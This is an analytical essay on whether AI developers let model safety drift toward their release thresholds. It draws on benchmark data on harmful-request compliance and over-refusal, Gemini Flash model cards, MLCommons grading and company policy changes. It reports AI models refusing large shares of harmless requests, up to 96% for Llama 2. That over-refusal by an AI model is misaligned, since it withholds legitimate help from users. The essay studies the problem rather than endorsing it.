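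Wang and colleagues nearly reported a trade-off because, among their first seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks were also worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Comparing half a dozen well-known models therefore gives only weak evidence for or against a trade-off.

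### Successive models on the same test

Cui and colleagues tested several generations of models from the same companies. The table shows how many of the difficult harmless requests each model refused.

| Company | Successive models | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions from 2023 and one from 2024 | 57.4% → 38.4% → 12.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all with 70 billion parameters | 96.0% → 37.7% → 3.0% |
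| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% → 43.8% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.7% → 88.0% |

As OpenAI's and Meta's models over-refused less, they also became less safe. The last version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused only 62% of the harmful requests, and Cui and colleagues describe it as less safe than its predecessors. They found the same pattern in the newer Llama models. Google's Gemini, by contrast, became much safer and much more likely to refuse. A gate could explain this change too if Gemini 1.0 was below Google's own cutoff, but that cutoff isn't public.

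GPT-4-turbo, from OpenAI's next generation, was much safer than the last GPT-3.5-turbo but refused just as many of the harmless requests (12.7%). So OpenAI didn't use all of its progress to reduce refusals, whereas a developer at a fixed and binding gate would have.

The direction of these trends also depends on the test. Al Hasan and Biswas compared small Llama models on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. Over-refusal rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. On OR-Bench's difficult requests, the refusal rate fell from 87.4% for Llama-2-7B to 31.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

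### Google's Gemini Flash models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the model broke the company's content policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash in automated tests. The share of responses that broke a policy was 8.7 percentage points higher for text and 12.9 points higher for questions about images. The score for following instructions while remaining safe was 33.5 points higher.

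Google attributes the losses to training the model to follow instructions more closely, which led it to answer requests that earlier models had wrongly refused. Google's staff checked the flagged responses by hand and judged that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. They also found that the losses came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

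The card also gives figures for a preview from April 2025. The preview had already made 30.1 of the 33.5 points of improvement in instruction following, while text violations had risen by only 4.1 points. Between the preview and the final version, the instruction score rose by another 3.4 points and violations by another 4.6. Violations rose about ten times as much per point of instruction following in the second step as in the first. The second step looks like a poor trade-off on instruction following alone, but the final version was also considerably better at editing code and answering science questions.

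Evaluators outside the development team ran separate tests with hidden prompts, and Google uses the results to guide its release decisions. On these tests, the new model's content safety was similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This supports Google's explanation, because false alarms on one test may not recur on another. But a developer facing a binding safety gate would produce the same result, by holding safety steady on the tests that decide the release and letting it slip on the others. Google doesn't give scores for the hidden tests, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

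Later Flash models didn't continue the slide. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that both safety and over-refusal improved in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* report further falls in text violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) report mostly small changes, apart from a rise in violations in languages other than English. The table gives all the changes in percentage points.

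| Comparison | Text violations | Violations across languages | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | no figure |
| 3 Flash with 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash with 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash with 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | improved | "low" |
| 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

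Only Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the predicted pattern of more helpfulness and less safety. Gemini 3 Flash is evidence against the strict version of the prediction, because most of its improvement was in fewer refusals but some was in fewer violations. Perhaps the gate wasn't binding, or Google was fixing a regression that had attracted attention.

The changes in text violations add up to a rise of about 1.1 points since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would mean that Google has reversed nearly all of the regression. The sum is only rough evidence, because Google DeepMind revises the tests between cards and warns that the results aren't directly comparable. Many of the individual changes could also be noise. If a test had 1,000 prompts and each model broke a policy on 5% of them, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about one point. Chance could then easily explain the rise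 of 1.17 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not the rise of 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A more serious problem is that the cards report only changes in violation rates, so violations could have risen from 1% to 9.7% or from 20% to 28.7%. The prediction is about the distance between a model's violation rate and its cutoff, and both are unknown here.

### Why nobody can test for bunching

A bunching test requires many models and a shared, public cutoff. Google's record covers only six releases in a little over a year, and the company mentions "required launch thresholds" for child safety but doesn't publish them.

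Scores near 100% would spoil the test even with more models. In one of the jailbreak tests that Wang and colleagues ran, 11 of 22 models refused every request. A histogram of those scores would have a spike at 100% because no model can score higher, even though no regulator had set a cutoff there. Wang and colleagues removed the spike by averaging over three kinds of jailbreak, which made the test harder. A gate designer who wants to know whether developers are keeping surplus safety therefore needs a test that can measure safety above the cutoff.

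### MLCommons' grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, has tried to give developers a reason to care about more than a single pass mark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) includes incentives to improve safety among the project's long-term goals. This first version of the benchmark had 43,090 prompts covering seven kinds of hazard. The researchers tested more than a dozen models but did not name them, and they warned against using the preliminary version to assess real systems.

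The grades combine absolute cutoffs with comparisons to reference models. The comparisons can fix one weakness of an ordinary gate, because the reference can improve as methods do. Suppose the reference answers 4% of prompts unsafely, and a model earns a good grade if its rate is no more than half that. Developers who want only the grade will stop at 2%. If one of their models becomes the next reference, the cutoff falls to 1%, and after another round to 0.5%. Better safety methods then make models safer as well as more helpful.

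A lenient multiple has the opposite effect. If the grade allows one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, developers settle at 6%. The limit then rises to 9% with the next reference and 13.5% with the one after that. An absolute cutoff prevents this increase, so it makes sense to combine the two kinds of rule.

A moving reference also gives a large developer a reason to hold back on safety if it expects its own model to become the reference, because a very safe model now would make the test harder later. Refrigerator makers may have had the same incentive with the Energy Star label. MLCommons could weaken this incentive by choosing reference models from developers who aren't competing for the top grades.

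Having several grades helps in a different way. On the frontier used earlier, h(s) = 80 − 0.2(s − 90)², suppose the grade boundaries are at 95%, 97% and 99% safety, and customers value each step up as much as five points of helpfulness. Going from 95% to 97% loses 4.8 points of helpfulness, so the developer does it. Going on to 99% would lose another 6.4, so the developer stops at exactly 97%. The model is two percentage points safer than under a single gate at 95%, but still no safer than its grade requires.

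### What companies do at their own gates

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that a company's own safety gate can stop a release. The model's added capability gave OpenAI a clear commercial reason to release it, and the company would have done so if it had treated the gate as a formality.

This doesn't tell us whether OpenAI's other models have surplus safety. The head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a near miss. We would expect occasional near misses from a developer who aims just above the bar, but rarely from one who aims far above it. But training for longer and more complex tasks could also have unintentionally changed the model's behaviour, and one failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. We would learn more from the safety of a repaired version, especially if OpenAI published how far it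 was above the bar.

A company can also change the gate instead of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

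A serious argument for this condition is that if a careful company pauses while its rivals continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But the condition removes the gate when competition is closest. If two companies with the same policy are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause.

Changes like this make surplus safety hard to track. Suppose a company has a cutoff of 95% and a model at 96%. If it lowers the cutoff to 93%, the model's surplus grows from one point to three, even though the model is no safer. If selection pushes models towards the cutoff, later models will move down towards 93%. To check this, a researcher would have to record the cutoff that applied to each release as well as the score.

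A developer can also avoid a gate by deciding that it doesn't cover a particular model. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model". Yet OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had assessed as below the risk level at which it would withhold a release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4.1 was still below that level.

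Surplus can also disappear because a model becomes more capable. Google sets critical capability levels, at which a model could give people serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and places an alert threshold below each one. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google judged that it remained below the critical levels, partly because experts had to steer the model to get certain details. The margin below the critical levels had shrunk, but there is no sign that Google gave up any precautions to shrink it.

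### Rewards for exceeding the cutoff

The records contain hints about who outside the ranking might reward safety beyond what the gate requires, but nothing as precise as the estimates of what buyers will pay for an Energy Star label.

Business customers have the most obvious interest. Vidgen and colleagues spoke to companies that build products on other companies' models, and these companies wanted to compare models, avoid breaking the law and keep their products both useful and safe. But they may not be willing to pay for the safest model. MLCommons says that its speed benchmark, MLPerf, helped drive an almost fiftyfold improvement in speed, which shows how strongly developers can respond to a published score. But buyers benefit from speed directly, while much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people.

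Legal liability and regulation may explain why companies are stricter about some harms than others. Google has "required launch thresholds" for child safety, where the law is severe and public tolerance is very low. When Gemini 2.5 Flash became more permissive, Google found safety losses mostly in suggestive and hateful fiction, and reported child safety results similar to before. We would expect this if companies protect safety most where penalties are heaviest. However, employees who care more about children than about offensive fiction would make the same choice, and passing a required threshold isn't evidence that a model is safer than required.

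Reputation seems to be a fairly weak reward. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this violated commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a report that an AI governance expert called meagre and worrisome. The criticism may have had some lasting effect, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for four Flash models between May and September 2026. But such criticism mainly rewards publishing a report, so a company can satisfy its critics without making the model any safer than the cutoff requires.

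Staff can matter if they have power over releases. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the test results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and made the release decisions. It approved the model even though text violations had risen by 8.7 points, presumably because it accepted the explanation that these weren't serious. The council could be an important safeguard against very dangerous releases but do little to preserve surplus safety in ordinary ones.

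OpenAI gave up much more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than any of these examples required, but it did so because the model failed its safety gate. A company willing to give up a product launch rather than release a model that fails its own gate may still see no reason to pass that gate by a wide margin.

### Drift and its rivals

Measured safety can fall for several reasons, most of which don't involve a cutoff. The table shows how each should affect the records.

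| Cause | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | If the company lowers its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to the margin | rise, then stop near the cutoff | fall | unsafe answers rise to the new cutoff |
| Correcting over-refusal | may rise | fall | no change |
| Better safety methods | fall or stay level | fall or stay level | no change |
| New policy or test | measured rate changes, behaviour may not | may change | no change |

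Drift and the correction of over-refusal look alike in the first few releases. A company that thinks its model is too cautious will make it more permissive whether or not it has a gate, and it may accept some unsafe answers as a result. Llama 2 refused up to 96% of OR-Bench's difficult harmless requests, so Meta had good reason to make it more permissive. The two causes can be distinguished only by where the company stops. Drift continues until the model reaches the cutoff, while a company correcting over-refusal stops when further unsafe answers would do more harm than the remaining refusals.

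Better methods are the most likely explanation when safety and over-refusal both improve, as they did for Gemini 3 Flash, or when safety improves and over-refusal stays level, as with GPT-4-turbo compared with the last GPT-3.5-turbo. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also describes a model that is safer than Gemini 3 Pro and still refuses few harmless requests. But better methods can hide drift. If a new method would have cut violations by six points and the developer traded three of them for helpfulness, the developer would report a three-point fall and could truthfully call its model safer.

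Changes in policy or testing can produce a trend by themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models as judges, which agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful. A company that switched from one judge to the other could report a large change in safety without changing its model.

Everything Google has published about Gemini 2.5 Flash is consistent with both drift and the correction of over-refusal. Google could show which explanation is right by publishing scores it must already have: the one its hidden safety test requires for release, and those Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash received. If the older model scored well above the requirement and the newer one just met it, drift would be the better explanation. If both scored far above it, Google was correcting a model that refused too much, and stopped well before the cutoff forced it to.
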